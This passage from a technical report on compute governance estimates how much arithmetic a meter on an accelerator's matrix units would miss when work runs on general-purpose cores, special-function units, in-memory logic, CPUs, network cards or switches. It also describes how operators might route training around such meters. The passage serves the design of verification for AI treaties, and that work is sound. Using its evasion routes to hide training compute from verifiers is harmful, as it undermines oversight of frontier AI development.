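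### Integer arithmetic

The floating-point figures leave out some of the arithmetic that general-purpose cores can do. Each block of the A100 also has separate cores for 32-bit integers, which NVIDIA states can run at full rate at the same time as the fp32 cores. Programs mostly use these integer cores to compute memory addresses, but on paper they could add nearly as many operations as the chip's fp32 total.

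Arithmetic on small integers is faster still. Nvidia's general-purpose cores have an instruction that multiplies four pairs of 8-bit integers and adds the products to a running total. This counts as eight operations, compared with two for an fp32 multiply-add. The V100 can therefore do 62 trillion 8-bit operations per second without its tensor cores, which is four times its fp32 rate and half the fp16 rate of its tensor cores.

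The same factor of four appears in newer specifications. For a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, NVIDIA lists 24,000 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second and 6,000 trillion at fp32. A rack of ordinary Blackwell GPUs has an 8-bit integer rate of 720,000 trillion, 30 times as high. Most likely, NVIDIA removed most of the support for 8-bit integers from the tensor cores and left the work to the general-purpose cores. The specifications still label the Blackwell Ultra figure as a tensor core rate, so a verifier who relied on the label might wrongly assume that a meter on the tensor cores covered this work.

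Eight-bit integer arithmetic is fast but of limited use in training, because eight bits can represent only 256 evenly spaced values and the error signals in a backward pass vary enormously in size. Developers mainly use it to run finished models. Any integer operations they did use in training would count towards California's threshold but not the European one, so a meter built for California's definition would also need to cover integer circuits.

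### Chips from AMD, Google, Intel and Huawei

Other makers divide arithmetic differently among their chips' execution units. The table gives approximate dense peak rates in trillions of operations per second. For Google and Huawei, the vector figures follow from the vector unit's width and clock speed.

| Chip | Matrix units, 16-bit | Vector or general-purpose units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X (2023) | 1,307 | 163 (fp32) | 8 |
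| AMD MI355X (2025) | 2,500 | 157 (fp32) | 16 |
| Google TPU v5p (2023) | 459 | 14 | 33 |
| Intel Gaudi 3 (2024) | 1,835 | 29 (bf16) | 64 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 256 | 8 (fp16) | 32 |

AMD's chips have the most capacity outside their matrix units. Each of the MI300X's 304 compute units can do 2,048 matrix operations per cycle at 16 bits and 256 ordinary operations at fp32. AMD sells a close relative of the chip for supercomputers that run scientific simulations, which depend heavily on ordinary fp32 and 64-bit arithmetic. The MI355X doubled each compute unit's matrix rate but not its fp32 rate, so the ratio of matrix to fp32 operations doubled, as it did on Blackwell.

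The chips with vector units leave much less arithmetic uncovered. Google's TPU v5p has two cores, each with a vector unit that can start four instructions per cycle on 1,024 numbers each. At 1.75 billion cycles per second, that comes to 14 trillion operations per second, or twice that if every instruction is a multiply-add. Intel's Gaudi 3 has 64 vector processors, each handling up to 128 bf16 numbers at a time, but its matrix engines can still do 64 times as much arithmetic as the vector processors.

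Huawei's first Ascend 910 paired each cube unit, which does 4,096 fp16 multiply-adds per cycle, with a vector unit 128 fp16 numbers wide. The later 910B has two vector cores for every cube core. If the units are the same width, the ratio of cube to vector throughput would fall from 32 to 16, so the ratio does not change in the same direction for every maker.

These differences reflect the workloads each company expects its customers to run. A GPU has to run physics simulations and data analysis as well as neural networks, so it needs many general-purpose cores. On a TPU or a Gaudi, the vector unit only needs to keep up with the normalisation, softmax and activation steps around the matrix products. A matrix-only meter therefore covers a larger share of capacity on a more specialised chip.

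### From ratios to hidden operations

The ratio of matrix to general-purpose throughput determines how much a matrix-only meter can miss while the matrix units are busy. If both kinds of unit run at their peak throughout, the true total exceeds the reading by the reciprocal of the ratio, which is 25 percent on an A100 at fp16 and 14 percent on an H100. On Rubin, the gap is about 6.5 percent if the tensor cores work in fp16 and the general-purpose cores run fp16 at twice their fp32 rate, and 1.5 percent if the tensor cores work in fp8. The A100's gap is nearly as large as the 30 percent error that the European Commission accepts in developers' estimates, but Rubin's gap at fp8 would hardly matter for a threshold of 10^26 operations.

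Kimpson and colleagues use peak rates in a similar way to limit how much hidden work fits on a chip. Suppose that declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity over some period. Hidden work can use only the time that remains, so as a share of the declared format's full capacity it can be at most

γ · (1 − h)

where γ is the peak rate of the hidden work divided by the peak rate of the declared work. They give the example of an A100 that is half busy with declared fp16 work on its tensor cores. Hidden work in 8-bit integers, which run twice as fast on the same tensor cores, has γ = 2 and could reach 100 percent of the chip's fp16 capacity. A tensor core meter would record that work. If the hidden work has to run on the general-purpose cores at fp16 to avoid the meter, γ is 78/312, or one quarter, and the most that fits in the idle half is 12.5 percent.

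The formula assumes that hidden work starts only after the declared work finishes, but a GPU can run both at once. NVIDIA says the H100 can keep its tensor cores supplied with data using only a few threads, leaving the others free for general-purpose computation. A cautious verifier would therefore count the general-purpose cores as available for the whole period and allow for 25 percent in the A100 example.

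The ratio is less useful if the operator leaves the matrix units idle, because the meter then reads almost nothing and the amount of hidden work depends on the absolute speed of the other units. That speed has risen with each generation of Nvidia's chips, though the tensor cores' speed has risen faster. The fp32 rate of the general-purpose cores grew more than eightfold, from 15.7 trillion operations per second on the V100 to 130 trillion on Rubin. AMD's figure fell slightly from the MI300X to the MI355X.

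This growth matters because the legal thresholds are fixed. The next table shows how long 25,000 chips, running constantly at their peak rates, would take to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the American threshold of 10^26.

| Chip and units | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 general-purpose cores, fp16 | 59 | 594 |
| H100 general-purpose cores, fp16 | 35 | 345 |
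| Rubin general-purpose cores, fp32 | 36 | 356 |
| Rubin tensor cores, 4-bit | 0.13 | 1.3 |

A cluster of 100,000 Rubin chips could thus reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 89 days without using its tensor cores, if it could sustain its peak speed. With the tensor cores, it would need less than eight hours at 4-bit precision, so an operator who avoided them would give up more than 99 percent of the cluster's speed. As tensor cores get faster relative to the other units, avoiding them wastes more of a cluster's speed, but an operator can compensate with a larger cluster.

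### Chips without a separate matrix unit

Some accelerators have no matrix unit. The Cerebras WSE-3, a processor made from an entire silicon wafer, has about 900,000 small cores, each with its own memory and arithmetic circuits. To multiply two matrices, it spreads one across the cores and sends the numbers of the other through the grid of cores. Each core multiplies the numbers it receives by the numbers it holds and adds the products to its running totals. The same cores also do the normalisation and softmax.

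A matrix-only meter has no natural meaning on such a chip. Taken literally, the term would describe a meter that always reads zero. The sensible equivalent is a counter on every core's arithmetic circuits, with the chip adding up the readings. That meter would record element-wise work along with the matrix products, so it would avoid the gap between covered and uncovered units on a GPU. However, it would need 900,000 counters that the operator cannot alter.

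Cerebras's cores can skip multiplications by zero wherever the zeros fall, while Nvidia's tensor cores can skip them only if the zeros follow a fixed pattern. A chip running a model with many zero weights could therefore perform far fewer than the 2mnk operations that the full matrices would require. A verifier would have to decide whether an agreement limits the operations performed or the full 2mnk.

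FuriosaAI, a South Korean company, builds its RNGD accelerator around tensor contraction. A tensor is an array with any number of dimensions, and a contraction multiplies two tensors and adds up the products along the dimensions they share. A matrix product is a contraction of two matrices that share one dimension. In attention, for example, one contraction can cover all the heads at once, where a GPU would compute a separate matrix product for each head.

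A tensor contraction takes two operations for every combination of positions along all the dimensions involved, shared or not, which is the same total as the equivalent matrix products. Some analysts argue that the operations of a tensor-contraction chip can't be compared with those of a GPU, because the chip gets more computation out of each number it reads. That is a good reason not to judge the chip's speed by its peak rate alone, but it doesn't change the operation count. An instruction count could be misleading, because one contraction can contain a few thousand operations or many billions. A meter would need to record the size of each contraction or count operations at the multipliers.

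Other designs, such as those of the American start-up d-Matrix, do matrix arithmetic inside the memory arrays that store the weights. A meter that covered such a chip's conventional arithmetic circuits but not its memory would miss nearly all the arithmetic. Groq's chips, which NVIDIA now sells in racks that work alongside Rubin systems, also rely on large on-chip memories. But they have separate matrix and vector units, so the split between covered and uncovered work is much the same as on a TPU.

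The most specialised chips have a model's structure built into the hardware. The American company Etched has designed a chip that runs only transformers and uses most of its area for matrix products, so a matrix-only meter would cover almost all the arithmetic it can do. Taalas goes further and fixes a particular model's weights in the circuitry. Its chips do a nearly constant amount of arithmetic per token at a given text length, so a verifier could estimate the total from the number of tokens without metering any arithmetic circuit. A chip with fixed weights also cannot train a new model from scratch, so a limit on training runs would largely not apply to it.

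## Can special-function units and other small circuits on the chip add much?

A GPU with meters on both its matrix units and its general-purpose cores would still contain arithmetic circuits that no meter covers. Most of them do one fixed job, such as computing exponentials or decoding video. A circuit is useful for rerouting only if it takes multiply-adds off the metered units. A circuit that only multiplies does not help, because the general-purpose cores still need an instruction to add the product to the running total, and that instruction could have done the whole multiply-add.

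### Special-function units

Special-function units approximate exponentials, logarithms and similar functions by table lookup and interpolation. The designers divide the range of inputs into short intervals and store three coefficients for each. The leading digits of the input select an interval, and the circuit uses the remaining digits, t, to compute

c₀ + c₁t + c₂t²

This takes about five operations and gives a result close to full fp32 accuracy.

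In an exponential-only benchmark, NVIDIA measured 4.9 trillion fp32 results per second on a Blackwell GPU and 10.0 trillion on Blackwell Ultra. The general-purpose cores of both chips can issue about 40 trillion multiply-adds per second, so the special-function units run at about an eighth of that rate on Blackwell and a quarter on Blackwell Ultra. Using bf16 doesn't increase throughput, because the instruction that handles two bf16 numbers at once runs half as often. For Rubin, the forum thread *Rubin SM Rumours* repeats an unofficial claim of twice Blackwell's rate at fp32 and four times at fp16.

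Blackwell Ultra's special-function units perform around 50 trillion operations per second, counting the interpolation steps. But the interpolation coefficients come from a lookup table, so a program can't use these multipliers to multiply two of its own numbers. Turning multiplications into additions through logarithms wouldn't help either, because each product would take two core instructions instead of one, even with all the logarithms computed in advance.

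Nvidia doubled the rate of its special-function units to speed up softmax, which delays the second matrix product in attention. According to Nvidia, the faster units raised forward-pass throughput for the DeepSeek-V3 language model by about 35 percent in fp8.

### The extra multiplication in Nvidia's GT200

The special-function units in Nvidia's 2008 GT200 generation could also do plain multiplications, and Nvidia counted these in the advertised peak. The GeForce GTX 280 had 240 cores running at 1.296 billion cycles per second. With three operations per core per cycle, its peak was 933 billion operations per second. Two of the three were the core's own multiply-add, and the third was a multiplication in a special-function unit. Each block of eight cores had two of these units, and each unit could multiply four pairs of numbers at once, according to *Heterogeneous Computing using GPGPUs*.

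NVIDIA reported about 93 to 94 percent efficiency in "optimized and directed tests". According to AnandTech, NVIDIA had made a similar promise for the previous generation, but it held in very few cases. Beyond3D's *GT200* reports independent tests in which graphics programs could not reach the peak of 933 billion. The extra multiplication seemed to finish only every second cycle, probably because the chip could not supply its inputs fast enough. General computing programs came nearer the peak, although the testers had not spent enough time with the chip to be sure.

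Matrix multiplication fell far short of the peak of 933 billion operations per second. *Hand-Tuned SGEMM on GT200 GPU 10% ~ 20% improvement of SGEMM*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports 439 billion on the Tesla C1060, a computing card with the same peak. That is 47 percent of the peak, but 70 percent of the 622 billion that the cores could do without the extra multiplication. A simple multiply-add test on the GTX 280 reached almost the same speed, 447 billion, according to VUB's *GeForce GTX 280 Details*, an entry in a university benchmark database.

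The lower figure is the right ceiling for training. Only the cores could do the additions in a matrix product, at one per core per cycle. That limited the chip to 311 billion additions per second, and so to 622 billion operations per second, however many extra multiplications it could do. Nvidia's recent peak rates leave out the special-function units. The A100's 19.5 trillion, for example, is 6,912 cores times two operations times 1.41 billion cycles per second. A verifier who takes the uncovered capacity from a specification sheet has to find out which circuits the figure includes.

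### Texture, ray-tracing and video hardware

Texture units read an image at a point between its stored pixels and return a weighted average of the four nearest values. This takes four multiplications and three additions per colour channel, or 28 operations for a four-channel sample. The H100 has 528 texture units, which together can return about a trillion samples per second. At 28 operations per sample, that would be roughly 30 trillion operations per second, or 3 percent of the chip's fp16 matrix rate. The GTX 280 could return 48 billion samples per second on 8-bit values and half as many on fp16 values.

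Some of this arithmetic could serve a matrix product, since a weighted average is a short sum of products. But the sample's position determines all four weights, so a program chooses only two numbers, and the circuit keeps only eight binary digits after the point. Trained model weights do not come in groups with this pattern. The stored values also have to reach the texture units through the caches, which limits how often the units can run at full speed. Of the small circuits on today's training GPUs, texture units have the most arithmetic that a program could partly control, though 30 trillion is a generous estimate.

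Ray-tracing cores test whether a line through a three-dimensional scene hits a box or a triangle. Nvidia leaves them out of its main training GPUs, including the A100, H100 and B200, but puts them in data-centre cards that also do graphics, such as the L40S. It advertises 212 trillion ray-tracing operations per second for the L40S, more than twice the 92 trillion of the card's general-purpose cores at fp32. The comparison is misleading for a meter, because ray-tracing cores run a fixed sequence of operations and return only whether the line hit something, and where. At tens of billions of lines per second, they return well under a trillion numbers per second.

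The H100 also has seven video decoders and seven JPEG decoders, which prepare training data. Together the video decoders can handle a few hundred high-definition streams, or roughly 20 billion pixels per second. Even at 100 integer operations per pixel, they would do 2 trillion operations per second, and the decoding standards fix most of the numbers they multiply by. AMD's Instinct accelerators also keep video decoders but drop most of the graphics hardware, and Google's TPUs have no texture or ray-tracing circuits.

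### Adders beside the cache

When thousands of threads update the same total, two may read the old value at once, so that one update overwrites the other. GPUs avoid this with atomic operations, in which a small adder beside the cache reads the stored number, adds to it and writes back the result in one indivisible step. These adders handle fp32 and, on newer chips, pairs of 16-bit numbers.

Nvidia does not publish a peak rate for the adders in the cache, but the connection to the cache limits how fast they can work. The A100's large cache can send 5,120 bytes per clock cycle to the rest of the chip. If it could also accept numbers that fast and add every one, it would do 1.8 trillion fp32 additions per second, or 3.6 trillion at 16 bits. The 16-bit figure is about 1 percent of the tensor cores' fp16 rate. Adding in the cache would not save the cores any work either, because they would need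 one instruction to multiply and another to send the product to the cache.

### Control processors

Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 cores based on RISC-V, an open processor design. The figure comes from a talk by an Nvidia vice president. RISC-V International's summary of the talk, *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), gives the range as typical of Nvidia's chips in general. The cores manage memory, power, security, video and the links between chips.

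The control cores are ordinary small processors, and a generous guess is that each does two multiply-adds per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second. Forty of them would do 0.3 trillion operations per second, about a hundredth of 1 percent of Blackwell's fp16 matrix rate. Nvidia has built a RISC-V core with a 1,024-bit vector unit, but according to RISC-V International, that core is in a separate deep-learning accelerator found on some other Nvidia chips. Even if all 40 control cores had that vector unit, they would reach only about 5 trillion operations per second.

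An operator would also have to load a program onto these processors. Petrie and Aarne explain that chips with secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, although an attacker with physical access can sometimes defeat the check with a precisely timed voltage disturbance. The greater danger for a meter is that these processors could interfere with its reading. One of them, which handles communication with the CPU, has access to everything in the GPU, and Petrie and Aarne consider such cores a promising place to run verification software.

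The proposed guarantee processor would be a larger arithmetic circuit than the control cores. Ideally, it could recheck the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 blocks. That would take about 1/192 of the chip's computing power, or 13 trillion fp16 operations per second, and a verifier would want to be sure that the operator could not use it for other work.

### Arithmetic inside the memory

Processing in memory could add far more compute. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory dies beside the accelerator. Each die holds many banks of storage that take turns on a shared connection. Processing in memory places small arithmetic units next to the banks, so all the units can work on their own data at once.

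Samsung presented the best-known version, HBM-PIM, in 2021. Each arithmetic unit has 16 multipliers and 16 adders for 16-bit numbers, according to *RED-PIM* (2026), and its instructions include an ordinary multiply-add. Unlike the special-function units, it can therefore do exactly the arithmetic that training needs. A stack has 16 independent sections with eight of these units each, running at up to 300 million cycles per second, a layout that *AME-PIM* (2026) describes in detail. The peak is

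16 × 8 × 16 × 2 × 300 million ≈ 1.2 trillion operations per second

*Inclusive-PIM* (2023) gives the same rate and compares it with AMD's MI250 accelerator, which does 45 trillion fp16 operations per second per memory stack. Arithmetic in the memory would add 2.7 percent to that. SK hynix's version, built into graphics memory, does about 1 trillion operations per second per chip. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this limited computing power the key weakness of such designs.

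The rate is low because the units can work only as fast as the banks deliver data. Each fp16 multiply-add counts as two operations and uses two bytes from the bank, so the units do one operation per byte. In HBM-PIM, the banks together deliver four times the bandwidth of the external connection. The same design in newer memory would therefore do about four operations per byte of external bandwidth.

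That allows a rough projection for current memory. HBM4 has 2,048 data lines per stack, each carrying 8 to 16 billion bits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026). At 10 billion bits per line, a stack moves 2.6 trillion bytes per second, so an accelerator with eight stacks, like Rubin, could do about 80 trillion fp16 operations per second in its memory. This would be 2 percent of Rubin's fp16 matrix rate but more than half of the fp32 rate of its general-purpose cores. A meter that covered the whole GPU die but not such memory would miss about as much compute as one that left out many of the cores.

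No mainstream accelerator ships with processing-in-memory (PIM) yet. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found little or no programmable computing in HBM. Samsung piloted HBM-PIM in AMD accelerators but had to give up memory banks to fit the logic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung makes LPDDR5X smart with logic unit in memory* (2026). Samsung's first commercial PIM product, presented in August 2026, uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory common in phones. It does about 1.2 trillion fp8 operations per second per package, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung bets on PIM while SK hynix keeps eye on HBM* (2026) describes it as a chip for running trained models on phones and tablets.

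The more important change may come in the base die, the layer at the bottom of an HBM stack that connects it to the accelerator. Samsung now makes this layer with a 4-nanometre process of the kind used for processors, and Tom's Hardware reports that it plans to put processing elements there for work limited by memory speed. Samsung gave no launch date. SK hynix has presented a similar concept and claims up to 5.15 times faster inference, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix touts up to 5.15x inference gains with custom HBM* (2026). Qualcomm has tested memory with a small compute die underneath, according to Hardwareluxx's *Qualcomm validiert HBC-Speicher*. The same article reports that Qualcomm plans to ship the first samples of an accelerator with this memory in the first half of 2027.

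A base die could hold matrix units. Because these reuse each number many times, the speed of the memory banks would no longer limit the die's arithmetic. Eight of Samsung's HBM4 base dies, each 11 by 12.8 millimetres, have a total area of about 1,100 square millimetres, compared with perhaps 1,600 for Rubin's two main dies. If a tenth of the base-die area held arithmetic as dense as that on the main dies, it would add about 7 percent to the chip's matrix rate. Heat might prevent this, and Samsung intends to leave the heaviest computation on the GPU.

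HBM-PIM's arithmetic units do not fetch their own instructions, which would make them easier to meter. The GPU sends each command, and all the units in a section of the stack carry it out together, as *Just-in-time Quantization with Processing-In-Memory for Efficient ML Training* (2023) explains. One multiply-add command thus sets off 256 operations, which a counter in the GPU's memory controller could record. But Nvidia's planned custom HBM moves the memory controller into the base die, according to Hardwareluxx's *Samsung soll Kunde von TSMC werden*, so the counter would no longer be on the GPU die.

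### Which circuits a meter should include

The table ranks the circuits by how much arithmetic a training job could plausibly get from them, so the ray-tracing cores come last despite their advertised speed. Rates are upper estimates, in trillions per second.

| Circuit | Rate | Share of the same chip's fp16 matrix rate | Use in training | Include in the meter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in eight HBM4 stacks (projected, Rubin) | 80 operations | 2% | Full multiply-adds | Yes, if it ships |
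| Texture units (H100) | 30 operations | 3% | Sums with linked, coarse weights | Preferably |
| Control processors (Blackwell) | 0.3 operations | 0.01% | Full multiply-adds, very slowly | No |
| Special-function units (Blackwell Ultra) | 10 function values | 0.4% | Softmax and similar steps | No |
| Atomic adders (A100) | 3.6 additions | 1% | Additions only | No |
| Video decoders (H100) | 2 operations | 0.2% | None | No |
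| Ray-tracing cores (L40S) | under 1 result | under 0.3% | None | No |

For the circuits marked "no", a verifier can add a fixed allowance to the meter's reading. Even if one GPU had all of them at these rates, they would produce about 17 trillion results per second, or 0.7 percent of Blackwell's fp16 matrix rate. It is less clear whether texture units need metering. Counting the samples they return would be enough, and a manufacturer could also disable them on chips sold only for training. Arithmetic in memory needs its own count, because a new generation of memory could multiply its arithmetic capacity without any change to the meters on the main die.

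## Can attached CPUs and network processors take over the work?

A meter on an accelerator records only what that accelerator's circuits do. The CPU and network cards in the same server have their own arithmetic circuits, registers and memory, and run their own programs. If the CPU multiplies two matrices and sends the product to the GPU, the GPU stores it like any other data. Even a meter that covered every circuit on the GPU would not record the multiplication.

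In an ordinary server, the connection between the CPU and the accelerator limits how closely they can share a job. *CoX-MoE* (Son, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed of the PCIe link between a CPU and a workstation GPU as about 32 billion bytes per second, a tenth of the speed at which the CPU reads its own memory.

### Packages that join a CPU and a GPU

Some products remove much of this bottleneck. Nvidia's GH200 joins an H100 GPU to Grace, Nvidia's server CPU. Grace has 72 cores and up to 480 GB of memory, which it can read at 500 GB per second, according to *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024). The link between the two chips is faster than Grace's memory, so the GPU can use that memory almost as if it were its own. AMD's MI300A puts 24 CPU cores and a GPU in one package, where they share the same high-bandwidth memory.

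These products make it unclear what "the chip" means in a metering rule. If the tamper-proof enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose surrounded a whole GH200, the CPU's results would reach the GPU without crossing the boundary, and the guarantee processor would need another way to count the CPU's work. If it surrounded only the GPU, those results would cross the boundary, but a manufacturer would have to build the enclosure into the module, across the GPU's fastest link to the rest of the server.

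### Vector instructions and matrix extensions

All current server CPUs have vector instructions. AVX-512, Intel's widest set, handles 512 bits at a time, or 16 fp32 numbers. A core with two AVX-512 units does 32 multiply-adds per clock cycle, or 64 operations if each multiply-add counts as two.

Each core in Intel's recent Xeon server CPUs also has a matrix unit, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). It works on eight registers called tiles, each of which holds 16 rows of 32 bf16 numbers. One instruction does 8,192 multiply-adds to multiply two tiles and add the product to a third. *GATEBLEED* (2025) gives the unit's top speed as 512 bf16 multiply-adds per cycle, or 1,024 with 8-bit integers. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, the bf16 speed is 1,024 operations per cycle, 16 times that of the core's vector units at fp32.

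Intel's Xeon 6980P has 128 cores and a base clock of 2.0 billion cycles per second, according to Phoronix's *Intel Xeon 6980P "Granite Rapids" Linux Benchmarks*. Its peak is therefore

1,024 × 2.0 billion × 128 ≈ 262 trillion operations per second

Xia, Cui and Cao (2026) arrive at the same figure for their employer's chip in *Efficient INT8 Inference of Small NLP Models on Server CPUs*. This one CPU's theoretical speed is 84 percent of the fp16 speed of an A100's tensor cores.

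Phoronix also lists a clock speed of 3.2 billion cycles per second with all cores active, which would raise the peak to 419 trillion. But CPUs slow down when they run their most power-hungry instructions. KitGuru's *Intel’s new Xeon 600 processors confirmed to clock up to 4.9GHz* reports that the sustained speed of closely related workstation chips depends heavily on the type of instruction. Xia and colleagues' fp32 peak of 19.7 trillion implies 2.4 billion cycles per second for vector instructions, compared with 2.0 billion for AMX. The base clock is the better estimate for a long job, but a verifier who wants a safe upper limit might prefer the all-core speed of 3.2 billion.

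Many server CPUs have no matrix unit. Intel sells a version of the Xeon 6 with up to 288 small cores and only vector instructions, so core count is a poor guide to a CPU's speed on matrix products. AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors also rely on vector instructions. Arm has designed a matrix extension, but *HiNa-MoE* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that server makers have not yet deployed it broadly. A version of Huawei's Kunpeng 920 does have it, and *SMEPilot* (2026) tested language models on that chip.

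Nvidia's Grace belongs with the vector machines. Each of its cores has four vector units 128 bits wide, so it can do 32 fp16 multiply-adds, or 64 operations, per cycle. At 3.1 billion cycles per second, the peak is

64 × 3.1 billion × 72 ≈ 14 trillion operations per second

Grace also has an instruction that multiplies very small blocks of bf16 numbers, which could at most double this rate. Grace's successor, Vera, which Nvidia pairs with Rubin GPUs, has 88 cores with six vector units each and would reach about 26 trillion at the same clock speed.

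The table compares these peaks with the accelerators that the CPUs serve, in trillions of 16-bit operations per second.

| CPUs | Accelerators beside them | CPU peak | Accelerators' matrix peak | CPU share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Xeon 6980P | Eight H100 | 524 | 7,912 | 6.6% |
| Two Xeon 6980P | Eight Blackwell | 524 | 20,000 | 2.6% |
| One Grace | One H100 (GH200) | 14 | 989 | 1.4% |
| One Grace | Two Blackwell | 14 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
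| One Vera | Two Rubin | 26 | 8,000 | 0.3% |

The CPUs in the first row have enough capacity to matter. Two of these Xeons have about half the fp16 capacity of the general-purpose cores on eight H100s, so a verifier who extended a meter from the tensor cores to the general-purpose cores but ignored the CPUs would still miss a third of the capacity that the tensor-core meter left out. However, this comparison uses the fastest Xeon of its generation, and many GPU servers have CPUs with half as many cores.

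### What CPUs achieve in practice

Measured speeds are far lower than peak speeds. *LIA* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured matrix multiplication with AMX at 20 trillion operations per second on Intel's fourth-generation Xeon and 40 trillion on the sixth generation, to which the 6980P belongs. The 40 trillion figure is 15 percent of the 6980P's peak, though a chip with fewer cores would have reached a larger share of its own peak. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) reports 320 to 395 trillion operations per second for each H100 in training runs on hundreds of GPUs. Two CPUs at 40 trillion each would add about 3 percent to a server with eight H100s at those speeds. This comparison favours the CPUs, because their figure comes from a multiplication benchmark, which is easier than a training run.

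Memory bandwidth is one reason for the shortfall. Xia and colleagues measured 700 billion bytes per second on the 6980P. To keep its matrix units busy, the chip has to do 262 trillion ÷ 700 billion ≈ 374 operations for every byte it moves, but the matrix products in BERT-large, with 256 tokens at a time, allow only 146 to 186 in bf16. Memory would therefore limit the chip to between 100 and 130 trillion operations per second, at most half its peak. AMD's CPUs face a similar limit. A pair of EPYC 9355 processors has a theoretical bandwidth of 1,228 billion bytes per second, according to *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026), a little over a third of a single H100's memory bandwidth.

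This limit is weaker for training than for running small models. If n tokens pass through a d × d weight matrix together, with two bytes per number, the chip does 2nd² operations and moves 2(2nd + d²) bytes, which comes to

nd / (2n + d) operations per byte

At d = 4,096, about 460 tokens are enough to reach 374, and training batches are much larger than that. The remaining losses come partly from converting one of the two matrices to the special layout AMX needs. Yang and colleagues also found that existing software used about 20 percent less of the available memory bandwidth when it spread a job over two processors instead of one. *CUTEv2* (2026) concludes that current software doesn't make full use of commercial matrix extensions. Better software could therefore raise the 40 trillion, so a verifier should not treat it as a ceiling.

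Recent comparisons between CPUs and GPUs mostly concern inference, the running of finished models:

- *DualPace* (2026) timed the steps of Llama 3.1 8B on a 12-core Xeon and on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. With vector instructions, the CPU could be nearly 100 times slower than the GPU. AMX narrowed the gap to about ten times.
- Yang and colleagues ran part of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, on a Xeon and on a workstation GPU. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. The CPU kept up with small and moderate batches, but the GPU pulled ahead as the batches grew.
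- *Toward Open ISA Supercomputing* (2026) ran the same language-model benchmark on Nvidia's Grace and on a fourth-generation Xeon. Grace read 587 tokens of prompt per second with 144 cores, and the Xeon system 489 with 112. When they generated text, Grace reached 50.9 tokens per second and the Xeon 14.0.

Reading a prompt is the most like training of these tasks, because the model processes many tokens together. In the last test, the Xeon's 112 cores read prompts only 44 times as fast as a single core, less than half the speedup that perfect scaling would give. Generating text one token at a time depends more on memory than on arithmetic, which is why Grace did so much better at it.

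Despite these speeds, honest operators already give CPUs part of the work, because CPUs have more memory than GPUs. Son and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on one GPU and cut the total running time by 40 percent by moving the attention step to the CPU, which freed GPU memory for more of the model's weights. In *Kairox*, Jiang, Gan and colleagues identify the CPU's lower computing power as the bottleneck of such hybrid systems. *SuperOffload* (2025) deals with training on packages like the GH200. In training, programmers most often move the optimiser to the CPU, and it does very little of the arithmetic. A GPU meter would not count any of this CPU work, but none of it is evidence of evasion.

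### Programmable network cards

A data processing unit, such as Nvidia's BlueField, is a network card with a small computer on it. Cloud companies use them to encrypt traffic, manage storage and isolate customers from one another without burdening the main CPU. BlueField-3 has 16 Arm cores. Each can do at most 32 fp16 operations per cycle, so even at a generous 3 billion cycles per second the card would reach 1.5 trillion operations per second, or 0.16 percent of one H100's matrix rate. BlueField-4 has 64 cores of the same design as Grace's. At Grace's clock speed it would do about 13 trillion operations per second, or 0.3 percent of one Rubin GPU's fp16 matrix rate.

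These cores can run any program, including a matrix product, but their throughput is limited by the bandwidth at which they receive data. Petrie and Aarne, who consider network cards a good place for verification hardware, describe Nvidia's ConnectX-8 as programmable and able to process 100 billion bytes per second. That is 50 billion 16-bit numbers per second, so a card that did one operation on each number would do 0.05 trillion operations per second.

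### Switches that add up gradients

Some network switches do arithmetic on the data they forward. In most large training runs, many workers (chips, or groups of chips, that each hold a copy of the model) process different texts at the same time. After each batch, every worker has a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that describes how that parameter should change. The workers must add their gradients together before updating the weights. Without help from the network, they pass pieces of the gradient to one another, and each GPU adds its own numbers to what it receives. With Nvidia's SHARP (Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol), the switches add the numbers as they arrive and return only the sum.

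Adding up W gradients takes W − 1 additions per parameter, or about one per worker. In the same step, each worker has processed b tokens at six operations per parameter per token. The additions are therefore a fraction

1 / (6b)

of the arithmetic in the forward and backward passes. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* used batches of 2.65 million tokens. Divided among 256 workers, that is about 10,400 tokens each, and the additions come to one part in 62,000, or 0.0016 percent. If each worker had just one text of 4,096 tokens, the share would still be only 0.004 percent. Some newer training methods, which Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses to model training across many small sites, let each worker take around 20 steps before it shares its results, which would reduce the share further.

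SHARP can add numbers and find the largest or smallest, but it does not multiply them, so it cannot compute a matrix product. Nvidia rates its Quantum-X800 switch at 14.4 trillion operations per second. The switch has 144 ports that each receive up to 100 billion bytes per second, so it can perform one operation per byte when all ports receive at full speed. That is 0.1 trillion operations per second per port, or 0.004 percent of a Blackwell GPU's fp16 matrix rate.

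### How verification proposals draw the line

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a taxonomy published in July, reviewed eight proposals for international agreements on AI. They divide verification into keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from going to unmonitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They limit their analysis to AI accelerators and leave consumer GPUs and CPUs to further research. Two of their main conclusions depend on that limit. They expect monitoring to work at low thresholds partly because their scope excludes general-purpose chips without built-in security. They also expect new chips to remain trackable because only a few companies make advanced accelerators and their memory. Ordinary server CPUs need neither the same packaging nor high-bandwidth memory. Only one of the eight proposals, a draft treaty from 2025, includes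 export controls on chips not made for AI.

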